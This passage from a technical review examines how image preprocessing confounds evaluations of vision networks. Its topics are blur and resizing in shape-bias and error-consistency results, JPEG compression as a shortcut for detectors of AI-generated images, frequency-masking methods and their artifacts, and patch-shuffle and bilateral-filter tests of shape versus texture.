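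Imagen's mistakes were also the most human-like of any model up to then. The measure for this is error consistency, which compares how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong on the same image with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two observers are each right on 80% of images and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of them. If they actually match on 80%, $\kappa$ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Imagen scored 0.31, and two people score 0.43 on average. Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to remove noise had made the model attend to coarse structure, and they presented the results as support for generative models of human vision.

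But Imagen's base model takes images of only 64 by 64 pixels. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether shrinking the pictures could have produced the human-like behavior on its own. They filtered the test images given to an open version of CLIP, which is not a generative model, and left its weights unchanged. The benchmark has 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. People had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds.

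| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, unfiltered | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, resized to 64 pixels and back | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred by 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Resizing alone raised CLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and its shape bias most of the way to Imagen's. Blur did slightly better on both measures but reduced accuracy more, as expected from a harsher filter. The effect held for almost all the models Wolff and colleagues tried. A standard ResNet-101 with a 3-pixel blur reached a shape bias of 0.8, about the same as the 0.78 Jaini and colleagues got by training a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. That 0.78 depended partly on the test images, since a noise-trained network had a shape bias of 0.57 when tested on pictures without the noise.

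As blur increased, shape bias kept rising, but error consistency peaked and then fell. Wolff and colleagues also designed a filter by optimization. The result was again a low-pass filter, with an error consistency of 0.38, though that figure may be slightly too high because they used all the benchmark images to design it. Their explanation is that people miss fine detail in a brief glimpse. They took a published model of how well people see gratings of each frequency, adjusted it to 200 milliseconds, and found that the best-fitting Gaussian had a width of about 2.5 pixels. Using the human sensitivity curve as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365.

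The change in accuracy could explain part of the gain. Error consistency can only be high if the model is about as accurate as people are, and the blur happened to lower CLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to exactly the human 0.72. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail made error consistency low, which suggests that not every distortion raises it. However, removing coarse structure also lowered accuracy drastically, so the two conditions were not matched for accuracy. A better control would be some other distortion that lowers accuracy to 0.72.

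The resizing explanation fits Imagen much better than the other two generative models. Stable Diffusion received images 512 pixels wide and Parti 256, yet their shape biases were 93% and 92%, so some other property must account for those figures. Their error consistency with humans (0.26 and 0.23) was lower than unfiltered CLIP's. Only Imagen's record for human-like mistakes therefore needed explaining, and resizing seems to explain most of it.

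CLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 with no change to its weights. A published shape bias therefore depends on the preprocessing as well as the network, and a difference between two networks with different input sizes may come from how much their images were blurred. Reports of shape bias should give the input size, the resizing library and method, and the order of the preprocessing steps.

### When compression gives away the label

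Detectors of AI-generated images can use compression as a shortcut. People often can't tell a generated picture from a photograph, so a detector has to look for faint traces that the generator left in the pixels. JPEG compression and resizing also leave faint traces. In many training collections, the real pictures are JPEGs from the web and the generated ones are PNG files, which store pixels without loss. A network can then score well by detecting JPEG compression.

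*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports this difference in compression between real and generated pictures in all six collections it lists. The team studied GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs, mostly saved at JPEG quality 96, with uncompressed pictures from eight generators. When they compressed the generated pictures, even at quality 95, ResNet-50 detectors labeled many more of them as real.

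That result alone doesn't prove that the detectors relied on compression, because JPEG may have erased the generator's traces. *CO-SPY* (2025) compared the average frequency content of 500 real and 500 generated images and found that compression greatly reduced the difference between them at high frequencies. To avoid this problem, Grommelt and colleagues tested real photographs of faces stored without compression, which contain no generator traces to erase. The detector trained on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, correctly labeled 80.45% of them real. This rose to 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. The most plausible explanation is that the detector had learned to associate JPEG with real photographs.

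Image size was a second clue to whether a picture was real or generated, as in the web collections described earlier, because resizing to 224 pixels shrinks a 450-pixel photograph more than a 256-pixel generated picture. A detector trained on 128-pixel-wide pictures from BigGAN recognized most real photographs but did worse on those with sides of only 100 to 150 pixels.

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) planted the cue deliberately. They trained three detectors on CLIP features and measured how each detector's score changed when they compressed a test image. A score of 0 means "real" and 1 means "generated". The table gives the average change over a range of JPEG qualities.

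| Training images | Change for real images | Change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only the real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only the generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

When compression only destroys evidence, the detector becomes less sure, and the scores of real and generated images move toward each other. Both sets of scores move in the same direction if the detector uses compression itself as a cue. Accuracy alone can fail to show which of these happened. When Ricker and colleagues compressed real and generated test images equally, as most robustness tests do, the accuracy of the second and third detectors fell in similar ways, although their biases were opposite.

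The same group tested six published detectors and found that each was biased under at least one of the transformations they tried, which also included WebP compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to gray. One detector, AIDE, became more accurate on one dataset as compression increased, which would have made it look robust on accuracy alone, but its scores were moving steadily toward "real".

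However, the summary score in *BIAS-ID* can wrongly indicate bias. It is the sum of the average score changes for the two classes, and a total far from zero counts as bias. Suppose a detector relies only on generator traces and labels everything else real. Erasing the traces would lower the scores of generated images, but the scores of real images are already near 0 and could not fall much further. The total would be strongly negative even though the detector uses no compression cue. Uncompressed real photographs that the detector wrongly labels generated are more informative, because their scores can fall. *Fake or JPEG?* used face photographs for a test of this kind.

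Compression can influence ordinary recognition too. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 pretrained networks and found that simple classifiers could often identify a picture's JPEG quality from a network's features. With vision-language models such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80% in distinguishing six quality levels. They then classified ImageNet pictures by finding the labeled pictures with the most similar features. Accuracy fell markedly for some networks, most of all vision-language models, when labeled pictures from the wrong classes shared the test picture's compression and those from the right class did not. Accuracy hardly changed when all the labeled pictures shared a compression level different from the test picture's. An ordinary compression test resembles this last case, so it would not have revealed the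 problem.

### Equalizing compression

The remedy is to give the real and generated images the same compression history. Grommelt and colleagues selected only real photographs already at JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated pictures once at the same setting. They didn't recompress everything, because that would have created a new difference, with the photographs compressed twice and the generated pictures once. They argue that, for the same reason, random compression during training reduces the cue but doesn't remove it.

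ResNet-50 detectors trained on the equalized images averaged 67.17% accuracy across generators when the test images were at quality 95, compared with 53.91% for detectors trained on the original collection. Guessing would give about 50%. When a further experiment also matched image size, average accuracy rose from 71.68% to 82.74%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Accuracy fell only when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures were tested on those from Wukong, another generator with 512-pixel output. It dropped by about 7 points, presumably because the shared size had been helping the detectors.

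*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) made the equalization stricter by saving every image through one program with identical quantization tables. Checking the file extension isn't enough, because a PNG may have been a JPEG earlier. Ricker and colleagues left out one set of generated pictures for this reason. Matching what the pictures show isn't enough either. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) found that even when generated copies closely matched real photographs pixel by pixel, they had more high-frequency content than the photographs.

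The problem persists in evaluations. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, checked 250 real and 250 generated faces from a test set on which one detector was almost perfect. All the real faces shared one quantization table and all the generated ones shared another, so a program could tell them apart using only the file headers. The detectors did little or no better than chance on a small set of screenshots, which could mean that they had lost the compression cue or that they didn't work on that kind of picture. Re-encoding both classes identically and retesting would help distinguish these explanations, but the team had not yet done so.

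Equalizing compression does not always overturn a result. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested detectors that are not trained on real and generated pictures, and so could not have learned the shortcut from them. Saving all the images at quality 95 changed overall AUROC by at most 0.01, though it halved a spurious trend in which one method seemed to improve under heavy compression. Resizing had a much larger effect. For one method, switching between resizing the pictures to 512 pixels and cropping them at their original size changed AUROC from 0.91 to 0.53 for BigGAN pictures and from 0.83 to 0.99 for Midjourney pictures.

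Some detectors seem to rely on more robust evidence. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested one built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable under resizing and JPEG compression down to quality 55, and dropped substantially only under strong blur or noise. By contrast, *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a mild blur, or a single resize followed by a JPEG save, lowered the scores of the trained detectors it tested by 19 to 27 points.

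## Keeping or removing bands of spatial frequency

Blurring, resizing and JPEG compression all remove the finest detail first. Removing only the coarse structure, or only a band in the middle, requires a filter that treats each frequency separately. A tester can do this by editing the image's Fourier transform, but the edit has side effects that can change a network's answer by themselves.

### Applying a frequency mask

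The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to each color channel.
2. Multiply each entry of the transform by a number between 0 and 1. The grid of these numbers is the mask.
3. Apply the inverse transform to get back to pixels.
4. Restore the average brightness and the contrast.

Most masks depend only on a frequency's distance from zero, $r = \sqrt{p^2 + q^2}$, in cycles per image. A low-pass mask is 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it. A notch mask is 0 within a middle band and 1 elsewhere. These radial masks treat stripes of every tilt alike. They also have the same value at $(p,q)$ and $(-p,-q)$; otherwise the inverse transform would produce complex numbers instead of pixel values. On a 224-pixel image, $r$ reaches 112 for upright gratings but about 158 for diagonal ones, so a band that ends at 112 leaves out the corners of the transform.

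Step 4 is necessary because the entry at zero frequency holds the average brightness. High-pass and band-pass masks delete it, so the filtered image averages zero and many of its pixel values are negative. Software that saves such an image as an ordinary file will turn every negative value black and lose much of the picture. The repair is

$$g'(x,y) = \mu + \frac{s_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{filtered}}}\,\bigl(g(x,y) - \bar{g}\bigr)$$

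where $g$ is the filtered image, $\bar{g}$ is its average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values before or after filtering, and $\mu$ is the new average. If $\mu$ is the original average of each color channel, the image's average color comes back, and a network may use it as a cue, as one did with the web collections described earlier. A fixed value, such as ImageNet's average, avoids this.

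The contrast needs restoring because bands differ greatly in energy. In natural images, as Wolff and colleagues note, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$ and power as $1/f^2$. There are more gratings at higher frequencies, since a ring of radius $r$ in the transform has a circumference of $2\pi r$. Between $r_1$ and $r_2$, the total power is therefore proportional to

$$\int_{r_1}^{r_2} \frac{1}{r^2}\, 2\pi r \, dr = 2\pi \ln\frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

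For four bands of roughly equal width, this gives the following shares.

| Band (cycles per image) | Share of power | Contrast compared with the full image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–28 | 71% | 84% |
| 28–56 | 15% | 38% |
| 56–84 | 9% | 29% |
| 84–112 | 6% | 25% |

A network may lose more accuracy without the lowest band than without the highest because removing the lowest band removes more of the image's power. Octave bands make the comparison fairer, because $r_2/r_1$ is always 2 and each band has about the same power. Multiplying the top band by four to restore normal contrast also multiplies the camera noise and JPEG traces in it by four, so it is worth running the test with and without this step.

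Networks can be very sensitive to brightness and contrast. Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 networks on grayscale pictures at 20% of their original contrast, with no filtering or added noise. When they left out normalization to ImageNet's pixel mean and variance, only 20 of the networks classified more than half the pictures correctly, even though the task had just 16 categories.

Masks that jump abruptly from 1 to 0 cause ringing. Suppose an edge separates a dark region with a value of 50 from a bright one with a value of 150, and a sharp low-pass mask removes everything above 14 cycles per image. The filtered edge overshoots by about 9% of the jump, reaching 159 on the bright side and 41 on the dark side. Ripples run parallel to the edge, one every 16 pixels on a 224-pixel image, and fade with distance. These ripples are a repeated local pattern, so the filter adds some texture even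 when it is meant to remove it. A mask that falls off gradually produces weaker ripples but lets through some of the frequencies it was supposed to block.

The borders cause a similar problem. The Fourier transform treats an image as if it repeated endlessly, with its top row touching its bottom row. If the sky is bright and the ground is dark, this creates an edge that was not in the photograph. Surrounding the image with mirrored copies before filtering removes this edge.

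### Texture tasks that depend on low frequencies

High-pass and low-pass filters don't cleanly separate texture from shape. As the first section explained, sharp edges span many frequencies, and coarse textures such as a zebra's stripes are low in frequency.

A network can also use phases to tell textures apart. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on normal patches and on patches that combined the amplitudes of one fabric with the phases of the other. Early in training, the network labeled both sets about equally well by their amplitudes. Later it did worse on the mixed patches, so it had begun to use phases too. The energy in each frequency band therefore does not fully describe what a network uses, even when the task is purely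 about texture.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to recognize tissue types, fabrics and ground surfaces, for which outlines hardly matter. They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, and applied it to the whole image rather than to small blocks as JPEG does. When they removed one frequency component at a time from the test images, they found that most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest components. A mild Gaussian blur barely affected the networks, while a light artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, lowered accuracy by as much as 70%. Using blur to test for texture reliance would therefore have suggested that these networks did not rely on texture, even though they were trained on almost nothing but textures.

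Removing the mean may account for part of this result. The lowest component of a cosine transform is the average of each color channel, and Şirin and colleagues put its contribution to accuracy at 28% for ground surfaces and 24% for tissue. A fixed network might fail on images without this component simply because their brightness is unusual.

Their retraining test doesn't have this problem, because they removed the low frequencies from both the training and test images and normalized each version separately. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, and for tissue it went from 84% to 88%. Finer detail therefore contained useful information that the original networks had not used. Şirin and colleagues believe that those networks relied instead on simpler background cues, such as shading and camera effects.

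They also trained linear classifiers on the features of large pretrained networks without changing the networks' weights. As they removed low frequencies from images of ground surfaces, accuracy dropped sharply for CLIP, stayed level at first for DINOv3, and rose by up to 1.5% for DINOv2. They conclude that CLIP is heavily biased toward low frequencies. But CLIP was not retrained on filtered images, so it may just handle unfamiliar images less well than the other two.

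### Adding noise to one band

A tester can also add noise that contains only frequencies from one band to the unfiltered image, then increase the noise until recognition fails. If a little noise is enough, the network or person is sensitive to that band. This method, called critical band masking, comes from research on hearing, and vision scientists later used it to study how people identify letters.

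Subramanian and colleagues applied this method to object recognition. They converted ImageNet photographs to gray, because it is unclear what noise in one band should mean for a color image, and lowered the contrast to 20% so that the noise would not push pixels past black or white. Then they added noise at four strengths in the seven octave bands described in the first section. The noise had the same power in every band, which suits natural images because their power is about equal from octave to octave. Fourteen people, with unlimited viewing time, and 76 networks sorted 1,100 of these pictures into 16 categories.

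For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and called it the observer's channel. Its center is the frequency at which noise does the most harm, and its height gives the peak sensitivity to noise. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the curve in octaves, the bandwidth is its width at half height:

$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.35\,\sigma$$

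The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as for letters and gratings, and its sensitivity peaked at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves wide for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues summarize this as two to four times the human width, although the widest channel was almost six times as wide. Noise coarser or finer than the human channel made the networks fail, while people could still recognize the images. The human figure is probably less precise than it looks, since the noise bands were an octave wide and an octave apart, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between people and networks.

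The channel's center, bandwidth and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias across the networks. Bandwidth alone explained 29%, and networks with narrower channels tended to give more shape answers. These are correlations, and the networks also differ in design, size and training data, any of which could affect both the channel and shape bias.

The result for adversarial robustness (accuracy on images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) is much more limited. The three properties explained 66% of the variance, but only among adversarially trained networks, which were versions of one ResNet-50 trained at about ten different strengths. With so few networks, three properties chosen at random would explain roughly a third of the variance by chance. Surprisingly, stronger adversarial training made networks more robust but also made their channels wider, and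 so less like the human one. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrowing the channel might improve robustness, though they left open whether the relationship was causal.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether relying on a particular frequency band makes a network more robust. They first studied networks trained to imitate activity recorded in different areas of the human visual system, along with several controls. They estimated each network's reliance on a band from the share of energy that successful adversarial changes put there. Across these networks, reliance on the human band of 28 to 56 cycles per image had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. The team then trained new networks to rely on this band by scrambling all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training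 images. Reliance on the band rose, but robustness fell, and it fell further with the stronger treatment, so the correlation did not show that reliance on the band causes robustness. Encouraging reliance on low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best.

The scrambling method could be useful in ordinary suppression tests. Shao and colleagues randomized the phases of the unwanted frequencies and left the amplitudes alone, so each band kept its energy but lost its structure. This keeps the images from becoming faint, so their contrast doesn't need to be restored. In their training experiments, scrambling also shifted reliance to the intended band more precisely than filtering did. However, the scrambled band is still present and acts like noise with the same spectrum as the image.

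Filtering tests whether a network can perform its task without a band of frequencies, while adding noise tests whether unwanted content in that band disrupts the network. Noise can be disruptive even if the network uses nothing from the band in ordinary photographs. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods also give different results in people.

### Searching for a few frequencies that are enough

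The tests so far use bands chosen in advance, but a network might recognize zebras from a scattered set of frequencies that no single band contains. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) call such a set a frequency shortcut when a network relies on it to recognize a particular class.

They first studied artificial images made of random gratings. Each of the four datasets had four classes, one of which had gratings from only one quarter of the spectrum. ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four datasets, even when its gratings came from the highest-frequency quarter. In these classification tasks, the network seemed to start with whatever separated the classes most easily, whereas earlier research had found that networks fitting curves learn low frequencies first. Another class contained gratings from the whole spectrum, but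 in two of the datasets, removing half the spectrum from the test images changed the network's accuracy on that class by only one percentage point.

For photographs, the researchers used ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and ranked the frequencies by how much each removal increased the network's error. They kept the top 5% as the mask for the class and applied it to every test image. They counted a class as having a shortcut if its mask gave both a high true-positive rate (the share of the class's own images still labeled correctly) and a high false-positive rate (the share of other images now assigned to the class). With the zebra mask, ResNet-18 recognized 80% of zebras and labeled 12% of the other images as zebras. With the container-ship mask, the figures were 54% and 19%.

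These shortcuts could involve texture, shape or color. The zebra shortcut was mainly texture. The network confidently labeled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra". It also recognized only 3% of horses in a test set of drawings, toys and other artworks, where "zebra" counted as the right answer for a horse. A network trained on style-transferred images lost the zebra shortcut but gained one for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape.

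Removing frequencies one at a time can seriously underrate two that carry the same information, because removing either one does little harm and both end up near the bottom of the ranking. The method is also slow, because the work grows with the number of classes. By one estimate, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 8,500 hours (354 days) on a single graphics processor.

### A coarse-to-fine search on ImageNet

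The estimate comes from *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), which reduced the time to 220 hours. Its method divides the spectrum into square patches, 56 entries wide at first, and generates hundreds of random masks that each keep 60% of the patches. It filters a sample of training images with each mask and records the network's error for every class at once. The masks with the lowest error for a class go on to the next stage, which cuts the surviving area into smaller patches and again keeps 60% of them. After six stages, the patches are 2 entries wide and $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum remains. The method then returns the best mask for each class.

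Because each mask keeps many frequencies at once, the search can find combinations that the older method misses. The table shows the share of images in each class that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-10 still recognized with only 5% of the spectrum.

| Class | One frequency at a time | Coarse-to-fine search |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 8% | 88% |
| Ox | 2% | 90% |
| Tailed frog | 14% | 78% |
| Container ship | 54% | 76% |
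| Siamese cat | 80% | 98% |
| Zebra | 80% | 70% |

On the full ImageNet, the 2025 paper counts a class as subject to a shortcut if its true-positive rate on filtered images exceeds a threshold. The number of such classes depends heavily on that threshold. (CCT is a compact transformer that starts with convolutional layers.)

| Threshold | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
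| 0.1 | 343 | 421 | 520 | 781 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 33 | 54 | 142 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The count also depends on how much of the spectrum remains. After the third stage, with about 22% left, ResNet-18 has 642 classes above the 0.5 threshold instead of 22. But these images look almost normal apart from some filtering artifacts, so correct answers are expected. With 5% left, strong shortcuts are rare, though the search may have missed some because the team limited the number of masks to save time.

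Wang and his coauthors then compared classes with and without shortcuts on other test sets. Classes with shortcuts did better on newly collected photographs, on photographs with noise, blur or weather effects, and under a simple adversarial attack. The two groups did about equally well on black-and-white sketches, and classes with shortcuts did worse on a collection of cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions.

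Texture is a reasonable explanation. Most of the shortcuts correspond to surface patterns, and a foggy photograph of an animal still shows some of its skin, while a line drawing doesn't. A test set that keeps the textures can therefore make a network seem to generalize better than it does. The paper acknowledges that color may also contribute to the result on sketches. The comparison is between different classes, so it can't prove that the shortcuts caused the errors, because classes with distinctive surfaces may be easy in photographs and hard in drawings for any network.

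Networks with more shortcuts did not always generalize worse. CCT had the most shortcut classes, yet it was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 on new photographs (74.81% against 74.17%) and much more accurate on corrupted ones (57.73% against 48.85%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut does little harm if the network also learns other features of the class.

### Does the network rely on what is sufficient?

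The 2025 search shows at most that 5% of the spectrum is sufficient, and even that conclusion requires a check on false positives, which the search's criterion omits. A network that labeled every filtered image "zebra" would have a perfect true-positive rate for zebras. The search could even favor masks that cause this, because it selects for low error on images of one class and does not test whether the same mask makes the network assign other images to that class.

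The 2023 results show how large this problem can be. The network trained on style-transferred images recognized 49% of tabby cats in the artworks described above, and 93% after filtering with the Siamese-cat mask. But it also labeled 74% of the filtered pictures from the other nine classes as cats, so only about one in eight of its "cat" answers was right. The 2025 paper reports that a ResNet-18's accuracy on tabby cats rose from 27% to 89%, and presents this as evidence that the shortcut is present in the artworks. Without a false-positive rate, the rise could equally mean that the filter makes the network label most pictures as cats.

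A high false-positive rate could mean that the frequencies are specific to the class, as Wang and colleagues interpret it, or that the network usually labels any badly degraded picture "Siamese cat". A good control would apply random masks that keep the same number of frequencies at similar distances from zero. If the network still predicts "Siamese cat", the particular frequencies in the original mask don't matter much.

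Even a mask that passes both checks may not show what the network uses on intact photographs. When the 2025 team repeated its search five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the masks for "airplane" kept stripes in different directions. Evidently, several different sets of frequencies were enough, so the network probably did not need any particular set.

The strongest case on ImageNet, "window screen", has a similar difficulty. ResNet-18 recognized 66% of window screens in full images and 94% in filtered ones. The paper concludes that the network relies mainly on the retained frequencies. But removing the other 95% of the spectrum improved recognition, so those frequencies were also influencing the predictions, in this case often for the worse.

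Reversing the mask, so that it removes the 5% and keeps everything else, tests reliance directly. If this sharply lowers accuracy on the class, but removing a random 5% with similar energy does not, the network depends on those frequencies. If accuracy barely changes when they are removed, they were sufficient but not necessary.

### Frequencies inside vision-language models

Some studies from 2026 apply frequency analysis to a model's internal features. *Beyond Compression* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the original image's frequencies from CLIP and DINOv2 features. Like other probes, these show which frequencies are available in the features, but not whether the model relies on them.

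*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) comes closer to testing reliance. It arranged the image features inside a vision-language model on their spatial grid, removed the highest frequencies with a sharp low-pass mask, and continued the model's processing from there. Performance fell most on reading text and charts, and less on general visual questions. The frequencies in this test describe how features vary from one image patch to the next, so they don't translate directly into cycles per image.

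The wording of the question may also matter. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) found that longer, more polite wording spread the model's attention over a wider range of spatial scales and made its answers more stable when the image was corrupted. Attention maps are only indirect evidence of what a model uses, but a frequency test on a model that answers questions about images should include several wordings of the same question.

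## Shuffling patches and smoothing surfaces

Two other kinds of transformation separate shape from texture more cleanly than frequency filters do. Rearranging square pieces of a photograph breaks up shapes but keeps the texture inside each piece. Smoothing a photograph only where neighboring pixels are similar removes fine surface detail but keeps strong edges. Burgert and colleagues used both kinds to compare people with 12 networks.

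### Cutting a picture into tiles

Patch shuffle divides an image into a grid of equal tiles and puts them in random order. Patch rotation turns each tile in place by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) shuffled grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 tiles to destroy most of the shape in an image and keep most of the texture. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) used the same three grids.

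The grid size determines which shapes the shuffle breaks. On a 224-pixel image, a 3 by 3 grid has tiles about 75 pixels wide. If a dog fills the picture, one tile can hold most of its face, so the shuffle mainly disrupts the global layout. A 6 by 6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide, and its borders also cut through the muzzle and ears. Burgert and colleagues therefore treat the 3 by 3 shuffle as a test of global shape and the 6 by 6 shuffle as a test of local shape. This distinction depends on the object's size. A bird 50 pixels wide may fit inside one tile of the 3 by 3 grid, and the shuffle then moves the bird without breaking it up.

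Patch shuffle also adds things that were not in the photograph, most importantly new edges at the tile borders, where a piece of sky may meet a piece of fur along a straight line. In a 6 by 6 grid these lines repeat every 37 pixels, like the block borders in a heavily compressed JPEG but farther apart. Jiang and colleagues note that shuffling can also mix the object with its background. Patch rotation keeps the object's parts roughly where they were, but it also creates new edges and changes the orientation of directional textures, such as upright blades of grass.

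### The bilateral filter

The bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, as Gaussian blur does, but gives little weight to neighbors of a different color. For a gray image with brightness $f$, the new value at pixel $p$ is

$$g(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,f(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}, \qquad w(p,q) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(p,q)^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{(f(p)-f(q))^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

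Here $q$ runs over the pixels in a small window around $p$, and $d$ is the distance between $p$ and $q$. The setting $\sigma_s$ controls how quickly the weights fall as distance increases, and $\sigma_c$ controls how quickly they fall as the difference in brightness increases.

Suppose $\sigma_c$ is 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. If two hairs in a cat's fur differ by 10 levels, the brightness term reduces the weight by only 5%, so the fur blends into an even surface. If the cat and the wall behind it differ by 100 levels, the same term reduces the weight by 99.6%. The filter therefore averages pixels on the cat almost entirely with each other, and the outline stays sharp.

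The filter preserves strong contrast and blurs weak contrast, so it separates shape from texture only imperfectly. A zebra's stripes are texture, but they survive because black and white contrast strongly. The filter will also blur part of an animal's shape, such as the outline of a polar bear against snow, if it is as faint as fur.

### What each filter removed

Burgert and colleagues used the four measures described earlier, two for texture and two for shape, to check the filters on 800 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average of each pair, where 1 means no loss.

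| Transformation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur (σ of 2 pixels) | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur (plain average) | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Non-local means denoising | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Of the smoothing methods, the bilateral filter best balances removing texture with preserving shape. Non-local means, which averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, preserves shape equally well but removes much less texture. Gaussian blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter but preserves shape less well.

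The perfect texture scores for shuffling and rotation are less informative than they look. Both texture measures divide the value for the transformed image by the value for the original and cap the result at 1. New edges at the tile borders could add brightness variation and high-frequency energy, and the score would still be 1.00. The frequency measure also counts everything above 11 cycles per image as texture, which includes a good deal of outline but excludes the main pattern of the zebra in the earlier example, at 7 cycles.

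Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it. By their measures, about half the texture remains after the bilateral filter, and less than a fifth of the shape remains after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, objects to the method for this reason and adds that removing shape without removing texture is harder than the reverse.

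### People and networks on the same pictures

For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, such as "dog" and "airplane". Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had labeled with high confidence, so the task was easy to begin with. Each photograph had five versions: the original, a 3 by 3 shuffle, a 6 by 6 shuffle, a bilateral-filtered version and a gray one.

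Each of the 20 participants saw one version of each photograph, so the group provided four complete sets of answers. Each picture appeared briefly, followed by a patch of noise to cut short further visual processing. Participants then clicked one of 16 category names or a "not clear" button. The networks classified the same pictures. The table gives retained accuracy in percent for people and nine of the 12 networks.

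| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a modern CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
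| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when a bilateral filter removed fine texture and 83% when shuffling disrupted the global layout, but only 28% when a 6 by 6 shuffle also cut through object parts. A model that relied almost entirely on texture should have lost much more accuracy from the filter and much less from the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the apparent texture bias in earlier work may have been reliance on local shape.

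Comparing columns is the weaker part of this argument, because the 6 by 6 shuffle damages pictures more than the bilateral filter does. Jiang and colleagues based their reply on this problem. Comparing people with a network in the same column avoids it, since both saw the same damaged pictures. People did far better than the standard ResNet-50 on the 6 by 6 shuffle, so the pictures still contained evidence that the network failed to use.

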